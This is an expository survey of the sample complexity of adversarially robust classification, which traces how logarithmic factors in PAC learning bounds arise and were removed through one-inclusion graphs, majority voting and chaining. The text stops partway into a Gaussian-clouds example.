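# Sample complexity of adversarially robust learning and the role of logarithmic factors

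## What robust learning asks for and how its data needs are measured

Adversarially robust learning is a branch of machine learning theory about classifiers that must stay correct when someone alters their inputs. The standard case is image classification. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) describes a classifier that outputs 1 if a medical image shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. Suppose an adversary may change the value of every pixel by at most a small amount $\rho$ before the classifier receives the image. If $\rho$ is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images, and the right answer is the same. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way still often misclassify such altered images. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Adversarial examples can also be physical. *Theoretical Foundations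 of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions small stickers on real traffic signs that fool self-driving cars.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, which are expensive and slow to collect. So it matters how many examples a learner needs to produce a classifier that withstands these alterations, and whether it needs more than in ordinary learning, where nothing is altered.

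### The adversary and the robust risk

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label, 0 or 1. An image with $p$ pixels is a list of $p$ numbers. A perturbation map $U$ is a rule that gives, for each input $x$, the set $U(x)$ of altered inputs which the adversary may present instead. For the medical image,

$$U(x) = \{z : |z_j - x_j| \le \rho \text{ for every pixel } j\}.$$

Other maps could include rotations or shifts of the image. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) requires only that $U(x)$ is never empty. The learner knows $U$ in advance.

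The robust risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that a fresh example $(x, y)$ has some $z$ in $U(x)$ which $h$ labels differently from $y$:

$$R_U(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\text{there is a } z \in U(x) \text{ with } h(z) \neq y\,\big].$$

An example counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one $z$ in $U(x)$. The adversary chooses $z$ after the learner has fixed $h$. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the adversary cannot change the input, so the robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

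The adversary tampers with inputs only at test time. The training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the fresh example, and their inputs and labels are unaltered. A separate literature studies adversaries who corrupt the training set, under names such as malicious noise and data poisoning. A learner can be immune to poisoned data and still produce a classifier that a few changed pixels will fool, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro carefully distinguish the two problems.

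For example, let a threshold classifier $h_a$ on the number line output 1 for every number from $a$ upwards and 0 below $a$. Suppose the only examples are the number 1 with label 0 and the number 3 with label 1, each occurring half the time. Let the adversary move any number by up to 0.5. The threshold $a = 1.2$ makes no ordinary error, but its robust risk is one half, because the adversary can shift 1 to 1.3, where the classifier outputs 1. Thresholds above 1.5 and up to 2.5 have zero robust risk.

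If the adversary can move numbers by up to 1.5, the number 1 can go as high as 2.5 and the number 3 as low as 1.5. Both examples can then become 2, but their labels are opposite. No classifier gets both right, and the best possible robust risk is one half.

The problem is realizable with the smaller shifts, meaning that some classifier in the class under study has zero robust risk. No classifier in the class achieves this with the larger shifts, even though the clean data are perfectly separable. Theorists then use the agnostic setting, which does not assume realizability and only requires the learner to come close to the lowest robust risk of any classifier in the class.

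### Sample complexity

Fix a class $H$ of classifiers, for example all thresholds, or all neural networks of one architecture. Fix also an allowed excess error $\varepsilon$ and an allowed failure probability $\delta$. The sample complexity of learning $H$ robustly is the smallest number $m$ of training examples for which some learner satisfies

$$R_U(\text{output}) \le \min_{h \in H} R_U(h) + \varepsilon$$

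with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training set, whatever the distribution of the data. (If the minimum does not exist, an infimum takes its place.) In the realizable setting the minimum is zero, and only distributions with a perfectly robust classifier in $H$ count. If no finite $m$ works, the sample complexity is infinite and $H$ is not robustly learnable for that $U$. This is the robust version of PAC learning; the letters stand for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ covers the "probably" and $\varepsilon$ the "approximately".

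This is a worst-case number because it must hold for every distribution. Learning may take far fewer examples when the data has a favorable structure, and a study of one family of distributions can reach conclusions that look quite different from the worst-case ones.

One can ask for the sample complexity of a fixed class $H$ and perturbation map $U$, or for a uniform bound, which depends only on $H$ and holds for every map. The answers can differ enormously. If $U(x)$ is the whole input space for every $x$, only a constant classifier can be robust, so in the realizable setting all labels must be equal and a single training example is enough, however rich $H$ is. A uniform bound cannot be that small, because it must also cover the map $U(x) = \{x\}$, for which robust learning is ordinary learning and needs just as many examples. The results claimed in 2026 concern uniform bounds.

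### Learning by minimising robust errors

The obvious way to learn is to choose the classifier in $H$ that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set:

$$\text{choose } h \in H \text{ to minimise } \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } z \in U(x_i) \text{ has } h(z) \ne y_i\big].$$

This is robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM. When $U(x) = \{x\}$, it reduces to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method of ordinary learning. Adversarial training, a common practical defence for neural networks, fits the model to the training examples together with altered versions of them, and theorists treat it as a heuristic for RERM. Sample complexity measures only how much data is needed, not how long the minimisation takes. When an algorithm uses RERM as a black box, each run is called an oracle call.

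The classical reason to trust RERM is uniform convergence. With enough examples, the share of robust errors on the training set is close to the robust risk for every classifier in $H$ at once, so a classifier that makes few robust errors in training also has low robust risk. These arguments are about the robust loss class, which contains one function for each classifier in $H$. That function records the examples $(x, y)$ on which the classifier makes a robust error.

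RERM is a proper learner, meaning its output is always a member of $H$. An improper learner may output any classifier, and the usual choice is a majority vote of several trained classifiers. For example, suppose each classifier in $H$ outputs 1 inside an interval on the line and 0 outside it. The majority vote of the intervals $[0,1]$, $[2,3]$ and $[0,3]$ outputs 1 on the first two intervals and 0 between them, which no single interval can do.

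In ordinary learning, this freedom is never needed to make learning possible, because ERM succeeds whenever any learner does. Robust learning can require it, as Montasser and colleagues showed by constructing a very simple class and a perturbation map on which every proper learner fails, no matter how many examples it gets, while an improper learner succeeds.

### VC dimension and its dual

Any bound must depend on how rich $H$ is, because a learner cannot generalize from data if $H$ can fit every pattern. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of $n$ points if its members produce all $2^n$ possible labellings of them. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

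Thresholds have $d = 1$ because they can label a single point either way, but no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals have $d = 2$ because we can choose an interval that covers both of any two points, either one alone, or neither, but no interval covers the outer two of three points without covering the middle one.

The dual VC dimension $d^*$ comes from exchanging points and classifiers. Kleer and Simon (2021), in *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions*, describe this with a table of zeros and ones that has a row for each classifier and a column for each point. The VC dimension is about sets of columns on which the rows show every pattern. For the dual, one turns the table on its side and looks for sets of rows on which the columns show every pattern. Here are two intervals and four points:

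| | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval from 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The columns, read downwards, are 10, 11, 01 and 00. These are all the patterns that two rows allow, so $d^*$ is at least 2. For $d^*$ to be at least 3, some three intervals would have to produce all eight possible patterns. But as a point moves along the line from left to right, its pattern changes only when it enters or leaves an interval. With three intervals this happens at most six times, so at most seven patterns can occur, and $d^* = 2$ for intervals. Two thresholds produce only three of the four possible patterns, so $d^* = 1$ for thresholds.

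These examples are misleading in one respect, because $d$ and $d^*$ need not be close. Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that

$$d^* \le 2^{d+1} - 1,$$

and Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2024), in *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings*, note that some classes attain this value. They also give the bound in the other direction, that $d^*$ is at least the base-2 logarithm of $d$, rounded down. A class with $d = 10$ can therefore have a dual dimension anywhere from 3 to 2,047.

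For many natural classes, $d^*$ is far below its maximum. For halfspaces, the classifiers that cut space in two along a flat boundary, $d^*$ is about $d$. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) gives $d^* = d$, and Chase and colleagues find $d + 1$ for the closely related classes that hyperplane arrangements define. The gap between 10 and 2,047 is much larger than any logarithmic factor, so it matters a great deal whether $d^*$ affects the number of examples needed or only the amount of computation.

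### Sauer's lemma

Most of the proofs in this field count labellings at some point, and Sauer's lemma is the tool for it. In words: a class of small VC dimension produces few different labellings of any finite set of points, a number that grows like a power of the size of the set and not exponentially. As a formula, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces on $n$ points at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{en}{d}\right)^{d}$$

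labellings, where $e \approx 2.718$ and the second inequality holds for $n \ge d \ge 1$. The left-hand sum is exact for both classes on the line. Thresholds produce $n + 1$ labellings of $n$ points, one for each place where the cut can fall. Intervals produce one for each way to choose the first and last covered point, plus the empty one, which makes $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$.

With $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{24}$, far smaller than the total number of possible labellings, which is $2^{1000}$, or roughly $10^{301}$. Proofs usually take the logarithm of the count, which is at most $d \log(en/d)$. This is where a logarithm first appears beside the VC dimension.

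### Logarithmic factors

A logarithmic factor in a bound is a multiplier that grows as fast as the logarithm of some quantity. If the quantity goes from a thousand to a million, the factor doubles.

To prove an upper bound on sample complexity, theorists describe a learner and show that a certain number of examples suffices for it. To prove a lower bound, they describe distributions on which every learner fails if it has fewer than some number of examples. Often the two bounds agree except for a logarithm in the upper bound. The problem may really require the extra examples, or the proof may be loose, for instance because it allows for combinations of errors that never occur together. A lower bound containing the same logarithm would show that the extra examples are necessary, while a better learner or a sharper analysis of the old one would show that they are not.

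Three logarithms recur in bounds for robust learning. The first, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, already appears in the classical ERM bounds for ordinary learning. The second is $\log k$, where $k$ is the largest number of perturbations of any one input. It appears when a proof replaces each training example with up to $k$ altered copies and counts labellings of the enlarged set. The third, $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, usually comes from proofs that turn one learning problem into another. Montasser's 2026 bound for the agnostic setting still contains it, squared.

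The $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ factor is fairly minor, but $\log k$ can be large. Take a small greyscale image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and let each pixel move up or down by at most 8 levels. If every pixel is of middling brightness, each has 17 possible values, so the image has $17^{784}$ possible alterations and $\log k$ is about 2,200. If brightness is a real number, as in most of the theory, $k$ is infinite and a bound that contains $\log k$ gives no guarantee.

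The bounds are easier to compare with fixed values, here $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $k = 1{,}000$. In the realizable setting, ordinary learning needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ examples. With natural logarithms, a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 4.6 and would raise this baseline to 4,600, while a factor of $\log k$ is 6.9 and would raise it to 6,900. At $m = 1{,}000$, $\log m$ is also 6.9. In the agnostic setting, the corresponding baseline is $d/\varepsilon^2 = 100{,}000$, and at that many examples a squared $\log m$ is a large factor, about 130. The comparisons omit the failure probability $\delta$, which usually enters through a $\log(1/\delta)$ term added to $d$.

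These figures are useful for comparing how much more data each bound requires when $\varepsilon$ shrinks or the adversary gains options. They are not sample sizes to plan with, because the bounds omit constant factors (the notation $O(d/\varepsilon)$ means "at most some constant times $d/\varepsilon$"). The constants in the proofs can be larger than the logarithms in dispute. For instance, one step in Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument has a constant of 60.

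All the guarantees for robust learning that Montasser and colleagues knew of in 2018 rested on uniform convergence, and nobody had shown whether a finite VC dimension $d$ is enough for robust learning. Montasser in August 2026, and Hanneke and Shaeiri in September, claimed in independent preprints that a constant times $d/\varepsilon$ examples suffice in the realizable setting for every perturbation map, the same order as in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri also claimed that the order for the agnostic setting is $d/\varepsilon^2$, which again matches ordinary learning.

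## Where the logarithm comes from in ordinary learning, and how it was removed (1971–2026)

Even for ordinary learning, with no adversary, theorists took until 2015 to prove that a constant times $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough in the realizable setting. The earlier standard bound had an extra logarithmic factor, and most proofs about robust learning reuse the tools that introduced or removed that factor.

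### The classical bounds

Call a classifier consistent if it labels every training example correctly. A consistent learner outputs some consistent member of $H$, which in the realizable setting is the same thing as ERM. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that every consistent learner succeeds with

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

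examples. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, note that the bound essentially follows from even earlier work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They write it as a bound on the error after $m$ examples, which is at most of order $\frac{d}{m}\log\frac{m}{d} + \frac{1}{m}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$.

Every learner, consistent or not, needs at least on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. The $d/\varepsilon$ term comes from a distribution on $d$ points that $H$ shatters. One point has probability $1 - 8\varepsilon$, the others share the remaining $8\varepsilon$ equally, and coin flips determine all the labels. A learner can only guess the label of a point it has not seen. A sample of size $m$ contains $8\varepsilon m$ draws of rare points on average. If that is less than half the number of rare points, then on average more than half of them stay unseen.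 The learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected error is above $2\varepsilon$. The $\log(1/\delta)$ term arises because a single point of probability $2\varepsilon$ stays unseen with probability about $e^{-2\varepsilon m}$, which drops below $\delta$ only when $m$ reaches $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\varepsilon)$.

So the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on the VC term.

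### How counting labellings produces the logarithm

Suppose first that $H$ is finite, with $M$ members. A given classifier with error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ training examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding up these probabilities (the union bound) shows that at least one such classifier in $H$ does so with probability at most $M e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is at most $\delta$ once $m \ge (\ln M + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, so the number of examples that suffices grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

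If $H$ is infinite, $\ln M$ is useless. The classical way round this is to imagine a second sample of $m$ examples, the ghost sample, which the learner never sees. If some consistent classifier has error above $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least one half it makes at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes on the ghost sample (for $m \ge 8/\varepsilon$). Now pool the $2m$ examples and split them at random into a training half and a ghost half, which is equivalent to drawing the two samples one after the other. With the pool fixed, only the labellings of $2m$ points matter, and by Sauer's lemma there are at most $(2em/d)^d$ of them. Take one labelling with at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes in the pool. The random split puts all of its mistakes in the ghost half with probability at most $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. The union bound over labellings then gives

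$$\Pr[\text{some consistent classifier has error} > \varepsilon] \;\le\; 2\left(\frac{2em}{d}\right)^{d} 2^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

For this to be at most $\delta$, $m$ must be at least $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\log_2\frac{2em}{d} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$. Since $m/d$ is roughly $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(m/d)$ is roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses a version of the bound with explicit constants, whose right-hand side is $2(13/\varepsilon)^{2d}e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 59,000 examples are enough to guarantee success.

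The union bound is the most likely source of the looseness, because it is tight only when no two labellings can fail on the same split, and two labellings that differ at a single point nearly always fail together.

### Consistent learners that really need it

Some learners, though, do need the logarithmic factor. In the usual example, which Aden-Ali and colleagues trace through several earlier papers, the domain has $N = d/\varepsilon$ equally likely points. The class consists of all subsets of size at most $d$ (a classifier outputs 1 on its subset and 0 elsewhere), and the target is the empty set, so every training label is 0. A learner that picks $d$ points it has not seen and labels only those 1 is consistent with the training labels, but has error $d/N = \varepsilon$.

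This continues until fewer than $d$ points remain unseen. After $m$ draws, about $Ne^{-m/N}$ points are unseen, which equals $d$ at

$$m = N\ln\frac{N}{d} = \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are 1,000 points, and the learner needs about 4,600 examples, compared with $d/\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, to bring its error below 0.01.

A more sensible learner would label 1 only the points it has seen with label 1, and its expected error on this class is below $d/m$ for every target and distribution. The logarithm in this example therefore comes from the choice among consistent classifiers, since the class can be learned without it. But Aden-Ali and colleagues cite lower bounds from 2020 which show that proper learners cannot avoid the logarithm in general.

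Suppose each classifier labels exactly one of 101 points as 1 and the rest as 0, so that $d = 1$, and the data are uniform over the 100 points that the target labels 0. A proper learner must label some point 1, and its error is 0.01 unless it picks the same point as the target. It cannot distinguish that point from any other unseen point until it has seen nearly all the rest, which takes about $100\ln 100 \approx 460$ examples. An improper learner can label every point 0 and have zero error without seeing any examples.

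The logarithm also appears in much more natural classes. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, proved that for halfspaces in two or more dimensions there are distributions on which, with constant probability, some consistent halfspace has error of order $\frac{d}{m}\ln\frac{m}{d}$. The exception is halfspaces in the plane whose boundary must pass through the origin, where every consistent classifier has error at most $\ln(2/\delta)/m$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Such a boundary can rotate away from the target in only two directions, and the region of disagreement only grows as it rotates. A consistent classifier with error above $\varepsilon$ can therefore exist only if the sample misses the first region of probability $\varepsilon$ in one of the two directions. This has probability at most $2(1-\varepsilon)^m$, a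 bound that does not require counting labellings.

Geometers study the same question using $\varepsilon$-nets, which are sets of points that meet every region of probability at least $\varepsilon$ in some family. They can choose the points instead of drawing them at random. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recount that for halfspaces a good choice removes the logarithm in dimensions two and three, but that the logarithm is necessary from dimension four onwards. A learner has to use the random sample it gets, so it needs the logarithm from dimension two onwards.

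### Compression and the cost of naming examples

Sample compression is another common way to bound error, and it introduces its own logarithm. The learner keeps $s$ of its $m$ training examples and rebuilds its classifier from those alone. For intervals on a line, $s = 2$ is enough, because the learner can keep the leftmost and rightmost examples with label 1 and output the interval between them.

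The proof is short. Any fixed choice of $s$ examples determines a classifier, and the other $m - s$ examples are fresh data for it. If its error is above $\varepsilon$, it gets them all right with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon(m-s)}$. But the learner chooses which examples to keep after looking at all of them, so the proof must cover every possible choice. There are $\binom{m}{s} \le (em/s)^s$ of these, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error of a consistent output is at most

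$$\frac{s\ln(em/s) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-s}.$$

If the order of the kept examples matters, there are up to $m^s$ choices and the numerator contains $s\ln m$. Either way, the logarithm comes from having to specify which examples were kept. For $s = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this contributes about 56 to the numerator when order doesn't matter, whereas ideally it would contribute something near 10.

A variant of the unseen-points example shows that this logarithmic factor is unavoidable in general. The $N$ points lie on a circle. When all training labels are 0, the compression scheme keeps up to $d$ examples whose clockwise neighbours do not occur in the sample, and reconstruction labels those neighbours 1. When some labels are 1, the scheme instead keeps the examples labelled 1, of which at most $d$ are distinct. This is a valid compression scheme of size $d$ for the whole class, but on the empty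 target it reproduces the perverse learner, whose error remains $\varepsilon$ until the sample has about $(d/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ examples.

The logarithmic factor disappears if the compression scheme is stable, meaning that deleting examples it did not keep never changes its output. The interval scheme is stable, but the circle scheme is not, because deleting an example can leave its point unseen and so change which examples the scheme keeps.

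To see what stability buys, cut the sample into $2s$ equal blocks. The $s$ kept examples lie in at most $s$ of them, so some $s$ blocks contain everything the scheme kept. By stability, running the scheme on those blocks alone gives the same classifier, and the remaining $m/2$ examples are fresh data for it. The proof now only has to cover the ways to pick $s$ blocks out of $2s$, of which there are fewer than $4^s$. The error is therefore at most

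$$\frac{2}{m}\left(s\ln 4 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

and $\ln m$ is gone. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, are a well-known case. Kontorovich and Larsen credit Bousquet and colleagues (2020) and Hanneke and Kontorovich (2021) with essentially optimal bounds for them, by geometric arguments and stable compression. The first learner for all VC classes in the robust setting also rests on compression, but on a kind with the logarithm still in it.

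### The one-inclusion graph

In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a learner whose expected error bound has no logarithmic factor. It uses the one-inclusion graph, which is built from the $m$ training inputs and the new input whose label the learner must predict. Each vertex is a labelling of these $m + 1$ points that $H$ can produce, and an edge joins two labellings if they differ at exactly one point.

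The learner is given every label except the one at the new point. If only one vertex matches those labels, the learner predicts the label that vertex assigns to the new point. If two vertices match, they differ only at the new point, so an edge joins them. The learner fixes a direction for every edge in advance, and it predicts the label assigned by the vertex the edge points to.

Suppose the true labelling is some vertex $v$ and we hide each of the $m+1$ points in turn. The learner errs exactly when the arrow on the corresponding edge points away from $v$, so the number of leave-one-out mistakes equals the number of arrows leaving $v$. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any $k$ vertices in the graph have at most $dk$ edges among them. By Hall's theorem from graph theory, the edges can then be directed so that no vertex has more than $d$ outgoing arrows.

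For thresholds on three points, the possible labellings 000, 001, 011 and 111 form a path. If all arrows point towards 111, each labelling has at most one outgoing arrow, consistent with $d = 1$.

All $m+1$ points come from the same distribution, so the new one is equally likely to be any of them. The expected error is therefore at most

$$\frac{d}{m+1}.$$

No step of this argument sums failure probabilities over labellings, so the logarithm never appears. Li, Long and Srinivasan later proved that the bound is optimal for expected error.

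However, this bound holds only in expectation. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$) gives an error bound of $d/(\delta m)$ with probability $1-\delta$, which is a hundred times larger at $\delta = 0.01$. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the learner does much better than this. In 2023, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy refuted the conjecture by giving classes and distributions on which a version of the learner has an error of order $d/(\delta m)$ with probability at least $\delta$. The same group also fixed the learner by taking a vote over predictions from growing initial segments of the sample, and the robust proofs of 2026 use this technique again.

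### Voting

A parallel line of work kept the simple consistent learners and combined several of them by majority vote. In 2015, Hans Simon divided the sample into thirds and trained one classifier on the first third, one on the first two thirds, and one on the whole sample. The majority vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, so bounding the region where two classifiers err together is enough to bound its error.

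Simon's idea was to look at the second classifier inside the error region of the first. By the classical bound, that region has probability of order $\frac{d}{m}\log\frac{m}{d}$, so about $d\log\frac{m}{d}$ fresh examples fall into it. The second classifier is correct on all of them. Applying the classical bound again, this time inside the region, gives it an error rate there of order $\log\log\frac{m}{d}\,/\,\log\frac{m}{d}$. The product of the two is

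$$\frac{d}{m}\log\log\frac{m}{d},$$

which replaces the logarithm by an iterated one.

Steve Hanneke removed the rest of the logarithm with a learner he introduced in 2015 and published in 2016. It trains consistent classifiers on about $m^{0.79}$ subsamples, which overlap in a designed pattern, and takes their majority vote. Hanneke proved by induction over that pattern that the error is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/m$ with probability $1-\delta$. This matches the lower bound, so it settled the sample complexity of realizable learning up to constants. The learner is cumbersome, however, because it already needs about 230 classifiers at $m = 1{,}000$.

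Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2023 that the designed overlaps are unnecessary. It is enough to use on the order of $\log(m/\delta)$ subsamples, each drawn at random with replacement from the training set and of size proportional to $m$. This is bagging, a heuristic that Leo Breiman proposed in 1996 and that practitioners have used since. Aden-Ali and colleagues describe Larsen's proof, which has Hanneke's analysis at its core, as even more involved than Hanneke's.

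They then asked what the simplest optimal learner might be, and studied a majority vote of three classifiers trained on disjoint thirds of the data. In the unseen-points example with 3,000 training examples, each third leaves about 368 of the 1,000 points unseen. If each classifier picks its ten points at random from these, any two classifiers share 0.1 points on average. The vote is then wrong on at most 0.3 points on average, an error of 0.0003 instead of 0.01. The benefit depends on how the learner chooses its points. If it always takes the first ten unseen points in a fixed order, two classifiers share three or four points, and voting helps little at this sample size.

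A theorem has to cover every such rule. The key is a lemma about the probability $\pi(x)$ that a deterministic consistent learner, trained on a random sample of size $m$, errs at the point $x$. The average of $\pi$ over fresh points is the learner's expected error, which can be as large as $\frac{d}{m}\log\frac{m}{d}$. Its average square has no logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\pi(x)^2\big] \;\le\; c\,\frac{d}{m}$$

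for a universal constant $c$. Two classifiers trained on independent samples both err at $x$ with probability $\pi(x)^2$, so the lemma directly bounds their joint error, and three pairs give an expected error of order $d/m$ for the vote.

The proof groups points by $\pi(x)$, which measures how often the learner gets $x$ wrong. Let $R_i$ be the set of points where $\pi(x)$ lies between $2^{-i}$ and $2^{-i+1}$. If $R_i$ has large probability, many training examples fall into it, and the classical bound implies that the average error inside $R_i$ is small. But that average is above $2^{-i}$ by definition, so the probability of $R_i$ is at most of order $i\,2^i d/m$. Multiplying by the largest possible value of $\pi^2$ on $R_i$, $4 \cdot 4^{-i}$, gives terms of order $i\,2^{-i}d/m$, which sum to a constant times $d/m$. With $\pi$ in place of $\pi^2$, the factor $2^{-i}$ disappears and the terms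 no longer shrink. Montasser uses this lemma to prove his robust bound of August 2026, and notes that using the classical bound on the average of $\pi$ would have added a factor of $\log(m/d)$.

Aden-Ali and colleagues' high-probability bound still had a factor of $\log\log\min\{m/d, 1/\delta\}$ on the VC term, which they conjectured could be removed. They also proved that the iterated logarithm is unavoidable for Simon's original scheme. That scheme trains the second classifier on all of the first one's data plus new examples, so a badly chosen learning rule can determine the first classifier's mistakes and repeat those that the new examples don't reveal. Training the classifiers on disjoint thirds of the data prevents this.

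Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in June 2026. Where the 2024 argument bounds the average overlap of two error sets, they bound all its higher moments. The $q$-th moment is the probability that $q$ fresh points all fall into both error sets. They add these points one at a time, and at each step bound how likely a classifier is to err on the next point given that it erred on the previous ones. The resulting bound grows only like $(d+q)/m$ after taking the $q$-th root, and choosing $q$ close to $\log(1/\delta)$ gives an error of at most

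$$10^7\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this formula asks for about 13 billion examples, while the classical bound with its logarithm asks for 59,000. Nobody should read the large constant as a description of how the vote performs, since the proof makes no attempt to keep it small. It does mean that this proof improves the order of growth and not the guarantee one can compute at these values. The one-inclusion graph does better here: with Markov's inequality, its bound of $d/(m+1)$ guarantees an error of at most 0.01 from about 20,000 examples, fewer than the classical bound asks for.

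### The agnostic setting and first-order bounds

In the agnostic setting, plain ERM reaches the optimal order $d/\varepsilon^2$ without a vote. Estimating the error of one classifier to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The ghost-sample argument extends this to all of $H$ using $d\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the logarithm appears here as well. Alon and colleagues recount how Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand removed it between 1978 and 1995 using a method called chaining.

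Chaining exploits the similarity between labellings that the union bound ignores. It approximates each classifier by a coarse representative, then by a finer one, and so on, and bounds the estimation error of each refinement separately. By Haussler's covering lemma, about $(C/r)^d$ representatives are enough to come within distance $r$ of every classifier, where distance is the fraction of points on which two classifiers disagree and $C$ is a constant. There are more and more refinements to control as $r$ shrinks, but each one changes the classifier on only a fraction $r$ of the points, so it fluctuates less. A step at distance $r$ contributes about

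$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,d\log(C/r)}{m}}.$$

Summed over $r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on, this is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, because the factor $r$ shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows. Setting $\sqrt{d/m}$ equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $m = d/\varepsilon^2$.

The same formula shows why chaining does not remove the logarithm for consistent learners. A classifier with a small error $\tau$ differs from the truth on a fraction $\tau$ of the points, so the relevant fluctuation is about $\sqrt{\tau d\log(1/\tau)/m}$, and there is no larger term to make the logarithm negligible.

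A bound that tracks this dependence on the error level is a first-order bound. Write $L^*$ for the lowest error in $H$. The worst-case agnostic bound allows an excess of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ whatever $L^*$ is, but if the best classifier is nearly perfect, the problem is nearly realizable and ought to need far less data. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error is at most

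$$L^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^*(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability $1-\delta$. A matching lower bound goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. The formula gives $d/m$ at $L^* = 0$ and $\sqrt{d/m}$ when $L^*$ is a constant. In between, with $d = 10$, $L^* = 0.01$ and $m = 100{,}000$, and leaving out $C$ and $\delta$, the excess is 0.0011, where the worst-case formula gives 0.01.

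ERM does not quite reach this. Its bound has extra factors of $\sqrt{\log(1/L^*)}$ in the first term and $\log(m/d)$ in the second. Kontorovich and Larsen's results for halfspaces show that uniform convergence cannot avoid these factors in general. An earlier voting learner by Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy had the right first term, but a factor of $\log^5(m/d)$ in the second.

Mathiasen and colleagues went back to the one-inclusion graph. In the agnostic setting the true labels may not match any classifier in $H$, so they direct the edges between all possible labellings of the points, as Philip Long had done before them. They choose the directions by hiding a random half of the points, fitting the best member of $H$ to the visible half, and checking how often that fit disagrees with each labelling at a hidden point. The number of leave-one-out mistakes is then at most

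$$b + 120\sqrt{d\,b} + 7202\,d,$$

where $b$ is the number of mistakes that the best classifier in $H$ makes on the same points. In Long's version the coefficient on $b$ was 15. That is harmless when $b$ is close to zero, but otherwise it yields an error several times $L^*$, however much data the learner has. With coefficient 1, the learner's error approaches $L^*$ itself.

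## Early evidence that robustness can need more data (2018–2023)

In the worst case, ordinary learning needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Nobody knew the corresponding number for robust learning in 2018. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an easier problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They compared how many examples ordinary and robust accuracy require on one simple family of distributions.

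### Two Gaussian clouds

Their inputs are lists of $p$ numbers, and the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely. An unknown vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt{p}$ is the centre of class $+1$, and $-\theta$ is the centre of class $-1$. Each input is the centre of its class plus noise,

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is a list of $p$ independent standard normal numbers. A typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size about 1. The noise level is $\sigma = c\,p^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, so in high dimension the noise drowns the signal in any single coordinate, and a classifier has to add up evidence from many of them. The adversary may move every coordinate by up to $\rho$, as with the medical image.

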